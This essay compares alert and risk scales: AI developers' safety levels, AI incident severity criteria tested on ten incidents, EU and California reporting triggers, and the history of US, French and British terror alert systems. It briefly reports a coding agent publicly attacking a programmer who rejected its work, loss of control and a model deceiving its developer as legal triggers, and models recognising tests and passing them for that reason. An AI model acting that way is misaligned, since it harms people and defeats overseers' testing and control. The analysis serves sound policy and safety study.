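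A level also describes the protections a model should have, which may differ from those it has. The August Risk Report disclosed that a large body of contractor conversations had gone without bioweapon filters for eleven months, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". That rating covers the risk that remains after safeguards, so it can fall while capability rises. It is more useful than the capability level to an outsider who wants to know how worried to be.

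### Scales for harm already done

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts and scores them. The tracker rates severity on a five-point scale, separately for each of ten types of harm, with level 4 labelled "severe" and level 5 "catastrophic". A language model assigns the scores from the reports, and no score requires anyone to act. The scores are useful for spotting trends, but they depend on which incidents journalists and volunteers notice.

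In China, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It has four grades, from "general" up to "especially major", the same number Chinese authorities use for emergencies of all kinds. The guide is meant for the companies that run the services, so each grade is tied to a response, unlike the tracker's scores. It does not have the force of a regulation.

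The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 each set a single threshold for incidents instead of grading them, and only the reporting deadlines vary with severity. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

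### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria like these catch the incidents they are meant for. They built their own set, drawing on public health, finance, aviation and AI law, and applied it to ten incidents. At each step they asked whether the case needed a coordinated international response. A case could end as "escalate" (countries must coordinate), "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard".

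The criteria form a sequence:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope, as military uses are under many laws?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
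5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three were discards:

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
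| Users of Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, including children | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| A pro-Russian network of websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
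| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database open | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Low harm, but a sign of wider risk |
| Indian police broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

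The criteria worked best when an incident had a clear beginning, did serious damage and involved AI in an identifiable way, as in the espionage case. They worked less well for harm that built up from many small events. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a user would have fallen ill without the chatbot. One fake image might rate 2 or 3, but at the peak Grok's users were making about 6,700 an hour.

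The escalation of the two grouped cases is less well supported than the table suggests. By the scale's numerical descriptions, both scored 3 in several types of harm but reached 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. The descriptions also do not really cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues judged the combined harm to be severe, which seems right, but another assessor applying the scale as written could have stopped at 3.

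The ricin case shows a different weakness. Help with a chemical weapon is grounds for immediate escalation, but assessors must first answer whether AI played a role, and here nobody had confirmed that it did. A criterion designed to prompt action before harm is certain can therefore be delayed until investigators are certain about the cause, which they seldom are in the first days. The accused also had some background in toxicology, so discarding the case may well have been correct. Ten incidents chosen and scored by the people who wrote the criteria cannot show how often discarding such a case would be wrong, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently.

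### Why the legal triggers miss things

Gomez and colleagues compared their results with the AI Act and SB 53 and found four design patterns that lead to under-detection. Most legal triggers require confirmed harm, which is too late when a model's weights have been stolen or it has helped someone with a weapon. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models have promised somewhat more, including to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

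The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so a million harmful images from one developer could each fall below the threshold. European financial regulation handles this better. Its digital resilience rules require banks to add together related computer failures that share a root cause, so ten small outages from one faulty supplier can count as a major incident. Neither AI law has a working equivalent.

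Some thresholds can't be tested in time. To decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", an engineer would need a list of those obligations and a sign in the company's data that one was breached. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its figures for a catastrophe are exact but very high: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law has lower triggers for stolen weights and loss of control, where one injury can be enough, but a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people might meet none of these thresholds. The financial rules fall between the two, with tests that a bank can check on the day, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

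Some harms are continuous. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around half a million people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Laws written for events don't fit this kind of harm because it has no date on which to open a case. If a regulator treats it as an incident anyway, it counts as severe and international every week, so the trigger stays on permanently and soon means as little as Kilauea's orange alert. If the regulator doesn't, the system leaves out half a million people.

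Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate of a harm changes. Banks expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers could agree on common definitions, since OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment" (conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement) do not match. They would then monitor the rates continuously and report a spike or a sustained rise. This would make the trigger meaningful again, but it would treat the starting rate as normal, so a harm that was already too common when monitoring began would not trigger a report if its rate stayed steady. The system therefore also needs a fixed upper limit, which somebody outside the companies ought to set.

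### The scales side by side

| Scale | Quantity measured | Levels | Trigger | Action required | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Capability; for research, also expected pace of progress | Four thresholds, each met or not | Model or company meets the description | Planned safeguards and reports; delay only in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
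| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Capability | 2 in each of three areas | Model meets the description, or OpenAI cannot rule it out | Safeguards before release (High) or also during development (Critical) | Leadership, on staff advice |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Capability | One or two per area, with an alert threshold before them | Test results | Response plan at the alert; safety case before release at the level | Company governance bodies |
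| AI Incident Tracker | Severity | 5, for each of ten harms | A public report of an incident | None | A language model run by researchers |
| China's TC260 guide | Severity | 4 | An incident at a generative AI service | Response to match the grade | The service provider |
| EU AI Act | Severity, by type of harm | 1 line | Listed harm occurs | Report within 2 to 15 days | The provider, then the authorities |
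| California's SB 53 | Mostly severity | 1 line | Listed harm, or a model deceiving its developer | Report within 15 days or 24 hours | The developer |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Need for international response | 3 | Eight criteria in sequence | Coordinate, inform or nothing | Not fixed; tested by researchers |

In most rows, the organisation that assigns the level, or first decides whether a report is due, is the one whose model or service is in question. Volcano alert levels do not have this problem, because scientists assign them. Companies have a reason to do the rating themselves, since only they hold the test results and the records of what users did, but they also lose the most from a high level. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that it justifies mandatory reporting.

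Reporting by developers would still leave gaps. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) describes some state influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems and that intelligence agencies and journalists found instead. An incident scale that relied only on developers' reports would have stayed at its lowest level throughout these campaigns.

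## Tying each level to an action: why the United States dropped its colour codes

Nobody has to act on a score in the AI Incident Tracker, while an alert at Google DeepMind starts a response plan. From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States government rated the risk of terrorism with five colours, but the scale gave most readers nothing definite to do. Well before it ended, comedians were joking about the colours and police forces had largely stopped responding to them. Several faults contributed to this, and only some involved colour.

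### How the scale began

In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials kept warning of another. Grossman (2015) recounts in *The Problem of Warning* that one FBI warning held 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. Gordon Johndroe, who worked in the White House Office of Homeland Security, told Grossman that the public had "no baseline" for judging these warnings and could not tell whether the threat was greater this week than last. On 12 March 2002 the office's director, Tom Ridge, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System and set it at yellow.

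The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists the measures that a presidential directive attached to each colour. The last column is derived from the official dates.

| Colour | Name | Examples of measures for federal agencies | Time in force nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff; check buildings for weaknesses | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Test emergency communications; update procedures | Never |
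| Yellow | Elevated | Watch critical sites more closely; coordinate emergency plans | About 97 per cent |
| Orange | High | Admit only essential staff; move or cancel public events if necessary | 93 days |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government buildings; redirect transport | Never |

These measures were mandatory only for federal agencies. States, cities and companies could choose whether to follow the scale, because the federal government had no power to order them to act.

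The designers of the colour codes had meant to tie each level to specific actions. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), which drew on interviews with officials, found that agencies and local governments were supposed to spend a year working out what they would do at each level. The Homeland Security Council, made up of the president and senior officials, would then adjust the levels to produce the actions it wanted. But agencies and cities had more pressing work and never wrote the plans, and the colours went into use without them.

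### Nine years, mostly at yellow

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over the system in 2003, kept a chronology. DHS lists eight increases:

| Raised | Lowered | Where | Reason for raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | Whole country | Possible attacks on the anniversary of September 11 |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | Whole country | Reported plans against hotels and apartment buildings |
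| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | The coming war in Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Whole country | More threat reports before the holidays |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
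| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | Public transport | Bombings in London |
| 10 August 2006 | Red for three days; orange until 2011 | Flights (red only for those from Britain) | A plot to blow up aircraft |

The early alerts covered the whole country and the later ones a single sector, which was an improvement. Every increase was to orange except the last, which raised the level to red for flights from Britain. The change to red did little by itself. Airport security had already banned liquids from hand luggage, and the ban stayed in full effect when the level dropped to orange. Shapiro and Cohen counted 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert" in New York's five main newspapers that week, and only six mentioned the colours.

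### Why people stopped responding

Nobody had stated what would justify an orange alert. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked how DHS chose a level. In GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), officials said they weighed how credible the intelligence was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how severe the consequences could be. They had no threshold for any of these and considered the process "inherently judgmental and subjective". Such criteria were possible to write, since a federal plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its levels.

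In September 2003, DHS adopted a stricter internal rule for raising the alert level, which required detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. Less than two years later, it raised the level for public transport to orange after the London bombings, although its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said that the government had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Guarding trains against copycat attacks was sensible, but the rule did not allow DHS to raise the level for that reason. Shapiro and Cohen argue that by doing so, DHS taught local officials that it did not follow its own procedures.

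Local officials also got too little information to act on. GAO surveyed 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories, and 26 agencies and 43 states replied. For the orange alert of March 2003, 8 of 42 states reported receiving information about a threatened site or event. By December the number had risen to 15, but 34 of 41 said such details would have helped. One federal agency did not know which of its buildings was at risk, so it spread its guards over all of them. Many officials learned of the alerts from television. The police chief of Portland, Maine, told a Senate committee that he heard about changes in the alert level from CNN and got the official notice eight hours later.

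Shapiro and Cohen explain with Bayes's rule why this matters. After an alert, a building's owner should estimate the chance of an attack somewhere as

P(attack given alert) = P(alert given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)

and then divide by the number of targets the alert covers, if all are equally likely. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1 per cent, the government would issue an alert before 80 per cent of attacks, and it also issues one in 10 per cent of quiet months. An alert then raises the chance of an attack to about 7.5 per cent. If the alert covers 5,000 possible targets, each has a chance of about 1 in 67,000. An owner who stands to lose $10 million should spend no more than about $150 on extra guards, even if the guards were certain to stop the attack. If the alert covers only 50 buildings, the figure is about $15,000.

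Owners' trust in alerts depends on how often they think the alerts are false alarms. If they come to believe that the government issues alerts in 30 per cent of quiet months, the 7.5 per cent falls to 2.6. They will make that adjustment even after an alert that worked, because an attack that extra security has deterred looks just like a false alarm.

Specific alerts can expose the source of the intelligence, and owners whose buildings are not listed may relax. Attackers can also change targets, as the group behind the 2002 Bali bombings did after finding the American embassy in Jakarta well guarded. For these reasons, Shapiro and Cohen would rather have the government build trust than publish details. They propose that it negotiate a menu of measures with states and companies beforehand, along with the kind of intelligence that would justify each. An alert would then name a region and the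 measures wanted there. A plant manager asked to double the guard would know roughly how serious the intelligence was without seeing it.

The public got even less guidance. In a March 2003 poll, 73 per cent of Americans could name the current level, but in polls from about the same time only 57 per cent found the system useful, and 9 per cent had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Officials gave people little reason to change their behaviour. During the orange alert of December 2003, they advised people to go ahead with their holiday travel. Kenneth Allen, who led the Partnership for Public Warning, told Congress that this made the threat hard to believe. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), a web page from the scale's last months, advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit, stay vigilant and report suspicious items. Because this advice applied at every level,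 people had no reason to check the colour.

A police chief could respond to an orange alert with overtime and patrols, but a commuter could only worry or ignore it. Even agencies did not know what the others would do at red, the top level, in two national exercises in 2003 and 2005. One city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state after a radioactive release, but it had not told that state, whose own plan for red included closing the highways.

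Orange alerts also cost money, but the total is unknown. A survey of mayors put cities' costs at $69.5 million a week in the spring of 2003, but only 145 of 1,185 cities had answered, and nobody had told them what to count. An analyst at a Washington think tank estimated $1 billion a week by dividing a wartime security budget by the number of weeks it covered. GAO accepted neither figure. Its own data were patchy, but they suggest that federal agencies spent little, generally under 1 per cent of their homeland security funding. For the first two alerts of 2003 that GAO studied, which lasted 40 days in all, local governments' costs ranged from about $2,800 in one state to $28 million in another. GAO's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2004), a preliminary report, had already noted the agencies' concern about these expenses.

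Local governments responded by doing less. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert and did nothing comparable during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert and then stayed at yellow. Some agencies told GAO of "code-orange alert fatigue", meaning that a few days at orange drained their staff and budgets. Hospital doctors with alert fatigue stop paying attention to alerts, but a police force can run out of overtime even if it takes every alert seriously.

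Finally, DHS raised the levels more readily than it lowered them. It never lowered the country below yellow, and it kept flights at orange for more than four and a half years. This was largely because officials risked blame if they lowered the level just before an attack, and risked little by leaving it unchanged. But if the level never changes, people cannot use it to tell when they should do something new.

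### Suspicion of political timing

Many Americans came to suspect that the White House raised the level to help President George W. Bush. On the day of the August 2004 alert, in an election year, Howard Dean, a former Democratic presidential candidate, said on CNN that it was impossible to know how much of the alert was politics. In a poll that week, 40 per cent of respondents thought that increases in the level were at least partly political.

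Shapiro and Cohen report that the sociologist Robb Willer found evidence that alerts could help a president. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 3 per cent after the alert level went up. It rose by 2.75 per cent after major terrorism warnings of all kinds, once adjusted for the economy and other events. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although an alert contains no news about the economy.

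This shows that the White House could gain from raising the alert level, but not that anyone timed an alert for that purpose. The sample was also tiny, since the government had raised the level only six times when Willer published in September 2004. One of those increases came as the Iraq war began. Wars usually lift a president's rating at first, and statistical adjustment can do little to separate that effect from the effect of an alert issued at the same time.

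It is also hard to tell whether the colours themselves frightened people. The United States raised the alert for public transport to orange on the day of the London bombings, so a survey that week would also have measured fear of the bombings. In existing polls, few people reported changing their routine, which fits indifference better than fear.

A change in February 2003 is better evidence that something besides the threat influenced the level. DHS lowered it to yellow less than three weeks before the Iraq war, and its stated reasons included a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. An unnamed official told reporters that the administration also wanted room to go back up to orange when the war began, because going to red would mean closing public buildings and could cause panic. That motive had nothing to do with votes, but it meant that yellow no longer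 described the threat. It also exposed a design fault, which was that the action attached to red was so drastic that officials adjusted the lower levels to avoid it.

Ridge added to the suspicion in 2005, when he said that some people had been "really aggressive about raising" the threat level and that his department had sometimes asked, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen read this as a tacit admission of political pressure, but it could also describe an ordinary disagreement about intelligence. With no published criteria, neither Ridge nor his critics could show which it was.

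### The case for the colours

In 2009 the new secretary, Janet Napolitano, appointed a task force to review the system. Its members included governors, mayors, police chiefs and a former member of the 9/11 Commission. According to the summary published by Security Debrief, half of them thought a colour code "sufficiently clear, powerful and easily understood" to keep as one part of an alert, and half wanted to drop it because it had lost credibility. All agreed that any colour system needed substantial reform. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) adds that, if the colours stayed, the task force wanted three levels instead of five.

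The task force also credited the system with success inside institutions. Police forces, fire departments and companies had written detailed plans for different levels, some with DHS and some on their own. Shapiro and Cohen, who call the system a failure, agree that it gave state and federal planners a common language. GAO's questionnaires show that institutions did act on the levels, though unevenly. When the level rose from yellow to orange in December 2003, 16 of 40 states mostly strengthened measures they already had, such as patrols, and 6 mostly introduced new ones. Among 24 federal agencies, 10 mostly strengthened existing measures, while 8 mostly carried on as before.

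This record does not show whether the alerts stopped any attack. Shapiro and Cohen found no increase in the alert level that ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, but an attack that was deterred would leave no arrests to count. Planning did take place where people had a job to do at each level. The public had no such job and got much less from the system.

Most of the task force's recommendations would have suited any alert scale. It recommended alerting only the region or sector at risk, telling the public what to do, and explaining afterwards what had happened to the threat. Any raised level would drop back to "guarded", the new baseline, after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. The automatic drop matters most, because it requires whoever wants the alert to continue to make the case for it.

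### A successor that stayed silent

In April 2011 DHS replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which has two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is credible, specific and impending. Each alert was meant to describe the threat, recommend actions where possible and expire after two weeks unless DHS renewed it. In principle, these changes fixed nearly all the problems with the colour codes.

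DHS then issued no alert for more than four years. Grossman found that by May 2015 the system's Facebook page had over 32,000 followers but had never carried a post. Threats continued during this period: Grossman counted more than twenty plots that the authorities foiled in the first year alone, and in 2014 the White House warned about the Islamic State without using the system.

Two former DHS officials gave Grossman opposite explanations. David Heyman, a main architect of the system, said that warnings already reached the right people by other routes, so formal alerts would rarely be needed. Caryn Wagner, who had run the department's intelligence office, called it an improvement "written by people who really didn't understand how intelligence worked". Her criticism fits the definitions. A plot qualifies only if the government knows enough to call it specific and impending, and by then it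 can often arrest the plotters.

DHS later added the bulletin, a looser notice for general trends. The bulletin it published after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting was only the second NTAS announcement ever (HSToday, *DHS Issues New Terror Alert 'Bulletin' After Orlando Attack*). Bulletins then became common. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, DHS issued one warning of a heightened threat, though it had no information about a specific, credible plot (Security Magazine, *DHS issues a National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) bulletin*, 2021). The sixth bulletin since that month was to run for nearly six months (Security Magazine, *DHS issues national terrorism alert*, 2022).

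So a system built for specific two-week alerts was eventually used for general warnings that lasted for months, much as yellow had been. The bulletins still improved on yellow because each had an explanation and an end date. The last bulletin in that series expired in November 2023, and DHS published no more for a year and a half.

Alerts remained politically contentious after DHS dropped the colours. On 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran, DHS issued a new bulletin, which ran for three months. DHS expected low-level cyberattacks by pro-Iranian hackers, but Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) noted that there were no specific credible threats inside the country. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland* (2025),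 the committee's senior Democrat called it irresponsible to issue the bulletin without any context and blamed the president's actions for the danger.

In 2026 DHS was again criticised for staying silent. On 1 March, the second day of joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran, it had issued no alert, and HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called this increasingly hard to justify given what the department had done the previous June. In September federal authorities warned that foreign terrorist groups were still encouraging attacks in the United States, but the public learned of the warning from a news organisation that had seen the bulletin (ABC30 Fresno's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026)).

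For people who would have had nothing to do in response to an alert, a system that warns too rarely is better than one that warns too often. It costs cities no overtime and does not teach anyone to ignore the next alert. But a silent system can miss a real danger without anyone noticing that the system is at fault. The public also cannot tell whether officials have checked and found no threat or have stopped using the system. DHS could easily remove that doubt by publishing the date of its latest review. When officials keep warning people by other means, as they did in 2014, the threshold for issuing an alert is probably too high.

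### France and Britain

France also used colours, but its levels came with actions. Each of the four levels in its Vigipirate plan required specific measures, such as replacing litter bins with transparent bags or adding checks at government buildings. The prime minister's office could put these into force without persuading state governments. Yet the plan went to red after the London bombings in July 2005 and stayed there until 2014, when the government abolished the colours. Since December 2016 Vigipirate has had three named levels: vigilance, heightened security, and an "attack emergency" that is meant to last only as long as the crisis. Red lasted for years even though it came with clear actions, so a level also needs a rule for when it ends.

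Britain uses separate scales for threat and response. The threat scale, which was secret until 2006, has five levels and rates only the likelihood of an attack. During the August 2006 aircraft plot, the level rose to "critical", meaning that an attack was expected imminently, then fell to "severe", meaning that one was highly likely (definitions from DHS 2006). The response scale covers security measures at particular sites and has three levels: normal, heightened and exceptional. The people responsible for a site choose its response level based on the threat level and the site's own weaknesses, and they do not publish it.

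With this design, intelligence analysts can raise the threat level without closing any buildings, which American officials could not do in February 2003. The separation also hides security measures from terrorists. But the public sees only the threat level, and the usual advice to be vigilant is no more useful in Britain than it was in the United States.

### Who does what at each level

Before publishing a scale, the designer should write down who does what at each level, and delete any level at which everyone would do the same as at the level below. The American scale's green and blue levels fail this test, because they called for training staff and testing telephones, which an agency should do regardless of the threat. Deleting them leaves three levels, as the task force wanted, with yellow as the baseline below orange and red.

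The British threat scale also partly fails to tie each level to its own action. Sites usually respond normally at both "low" and "moderate", and step up their response at both "substantial" and "severe". The finer steps may help analysts describe trends, which is a fair reason to keep five levels on an internal scale, but they do not help a reader who must decide what to do.

Each action needs a named person or organisation that has agreed to it and can pay for it. The American designers assumed that others would supply the actions later, but nobody did. Officials must also be willing to order the action, or they will avoid the level as they avoided red. Rehearsing the actions is worthwhile because only an exercise is likely to reveal conflicts, such as one state closing a road that its neighbour plans to use for evacuation. For a railway, a usable entry for orange might be that the transport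 police double their patrols at six named stations for 15 days, the operator removes the litter bins, and passengers do nothing different.

If a level lists no action for the public, the alert should go only to those who have something to do. The government may still owe the public an explanation, which it can publish without a level. OpenAI's scale partly meets this standard, since the company dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 and kept the two levels that require safeguards. But its framework assigns work to OpenAI's own staff. A health ministry or power company told that a model has reached "High" will not find its own task there, so someone would have to agree on one with it before the alert arrives.

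## Setting the thresholds and the rules for moving between levels

A threshold belongs at the point where the action attached to it becomes worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the danger comes, avoids a loss of L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C every time. Someone who skips it loses L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. The precaution pays when p × L is greater than C, or

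p > C ÷ L

Forecasters use the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it avoids. If a precaution costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. Skipping it loses 0.8 on average at a probability of 4 per cent, which is less than the precaution costs, and 1.2 at 6 per cent, which is more.

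L is the loss that the precaution prevents, which may be less than the total damage. If the precaution above prevented only half of the 20, the threshold would double to 10 per cent.

Someone who always acts when the probability is exactly 5 per cent will act needlessly about 19 times out of 20 and still break even, so a high share of false alarms does not prove that a threshold is too low. But the rule ignores how one decision affects later ones. If a needless evacuation makes people slower to leave next time, that harm should be included in C, which raises the threshold.

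The right threshold for acting depends on how much acting costs and how much it would save. A shopkeeper beside a river might spend £50 on carrying stock upstairs and save £5,000 if it floods, so moving the stock is worthwhile once the chance of a flood reaches 1 per cent. A factory that has to stop production might spend £20,000 to save £100,000, so it should wait for 20 per cent. If a single flood warning is issued at 10 per cent, the shopkeeper gets no warning when the chance is 5 per cent, and the factory stops too soon when it is 12 per cent. The forecaster can publish the probability and let each of them compare it with their own cost divided by their savings, or set one level at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent and state whom each is for.

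The rule is hard to apply to catastrophes. If the loss is 100,000 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.001 per cent, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is above or below that. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends numerical estimates where the records allow them, as with cyberattacks, and written scenarios where the margin of error is too wide. Developers can also use a capability threshold, testing whether the model could supply a step that attackers lack, which is easier than estimating the chance of an attack. In doubtful cases, the rule still favours choosing the higher level when the loss would be enormous and the precaution is fairly cheap, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with biology in 2025.

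### What a positive test is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of AI models have a dangerous ability. A test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the ability, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 models without it. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct.

The test is still useful. Before it, each model had a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, below the 5 per cent threshold. Afterwards, a flagged model has a 27 per cent chance and an unflagged one about 0.2 per cent, so the developer knows which models need its extra filters. A more drastic step, such as withholding the model, might be worthwhile only above 50 per cent, so one flag would not be enough to justify it.

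A second test can supply the rest if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table shows two tests with the same accuracy applied to the same 1,000 models.

| What counts as a flag | Dangerous models flagged, of 20 | Harmless models flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests, independent | about 16 | about 2 | 87% |
| Both tests, correlated | about 17 | about 25 | 41% |
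| Either test, independent | about 20 | about 96 | 17% |

In the correlated row, the second test repeats half of the first one's false flags and catches 95 per cent of the dangerous models that the first one caught. This could happen if both tests asked textbook questions about viruses. A model that had memorised the textbooks would do well on both, even if it could not help anyone in a laboratory. If the two tests always agreed, the figure would stay at 27 per cent. Money for a second test is better spent on a different kind of test, such as an uplift study, than on more textbook questions.

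Requiring both flags also means missing more dangerous models. If the tests are independent, the developer would miss nearly 4 of the 20, compared with 2 for a single test. Either flag should be enough to trigger a cheap precaution, but the developer should wait for both before taking an expensive one.

All these figures depend on the 2 per cent base rate, which is invented. The real base rate is unknown, and it rises as developers build stronger models. If 20 per cent of models had the ability, a single flag would be right 82 per cent of the time. A developer that publishes a test result should therefore also publish the base rate it assumed.

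A clean result is less reliable than the table implies. Capability tests give only a lower bound, as Caputo and colleagues point out, because a user with better prompts may get more out of the model than the testers did. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also pass several tests in a row for that reason, so the tests' misses would be correlated.

### How many levels

Each level covers a range of likelihoods, so assigning one loses information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers put percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

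The researchers scored the forecasts by their squared error. A 60 per cent forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it does not, so lower scores are better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into a few bins, rounded every forecast to the middle of its bin and scored it again. With three bins, for example, a forecast of 70 per cent became 83. The "superforecasters" in the table are the top 2 per cent of performers each year.

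| Bins | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7, unequal (the US intelligence scale of 2015) | 0.7% | 6% |
| 7, equal | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 562% |

Most people lose almost no accuracy with seven levels but lose an eighth of it with three. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their errors were so small to begin with, and because a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss with three levels was 55 per cent.

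Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy most at the ends of the scale. In the bottom bin, from 0 to 14 per cent, it raised their error by 86 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the middle bin. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. This matters for catastrophe alerts, whose thresholds tend to be low. A reader who should act at 5 per cent cannot tell whether to act from a level that covers 0 to 14 per cent. The 2015 intelligence scale did better partly because its lowest band stops at 5 per cent. Among ordinary forecasters, however, rounding slightly improved the median result in the bottom bin, so extra digits are useful only from people who have shown they can use them.

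The study has limits. Friedman and his co-authors rounded the forecasts themselves and did not ask anyone to forecast in words. On average, the forecasts were for 76 days ahead, so the results may not hold for dangers that are years away.

They also measured accuracy, but an alert level is meant to prompt action. If a police force would respond the same way to a likelihood of 60 per cent as to one of 70, a single level can cover both without any loss. Britain had seven threat levels from 2003, because security officials wanted finer distinctions among serious threats. In August 2006 it cut them to five, which the Birmingham Post described as a simplification. There were still only three levels of response for those five threat levels, according to the UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006). Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's practice of estimating, had likewise cut his grades of likelihood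 from eleven to five.

AI experts have not settled the number of tiers either. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists about 98 statements. The specialists broadly wanted different thresholds for different purposes but were unsure how many tiers to have, and several said it depended on the context.

Under the cost-loss rule, each distinct action has its own ratio of cost to loss and so its own threshold. A scale therefore needs one level for each action, plus a baseline at which nobody does anything special. For most organisations, that comes to three or four levels. A percentage beside the level can preserve the accuracy that Friedman and his co-authors want to save, for people able to use it.

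### Lowering the level before an attack

Officials also have to lower alert levels, and they find that harder than raising them. In November 2003 Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) raised the national threat level to "severe (general)" because of a credible plot. The police broke up the plot, but others emerged and the level stayed up throughout 2004. On 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered it one step, to "substantial". Six weeks later, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system.

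The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, found the decision "not unreasonable". By May, investigators had followed up and discounted the leads that had worried JTAC, and nobody had intelligence of a current plot. The head of MI5 said there was also a belief, "it turned out wrongly", that arrests in 2004 had weakened the terrorists.

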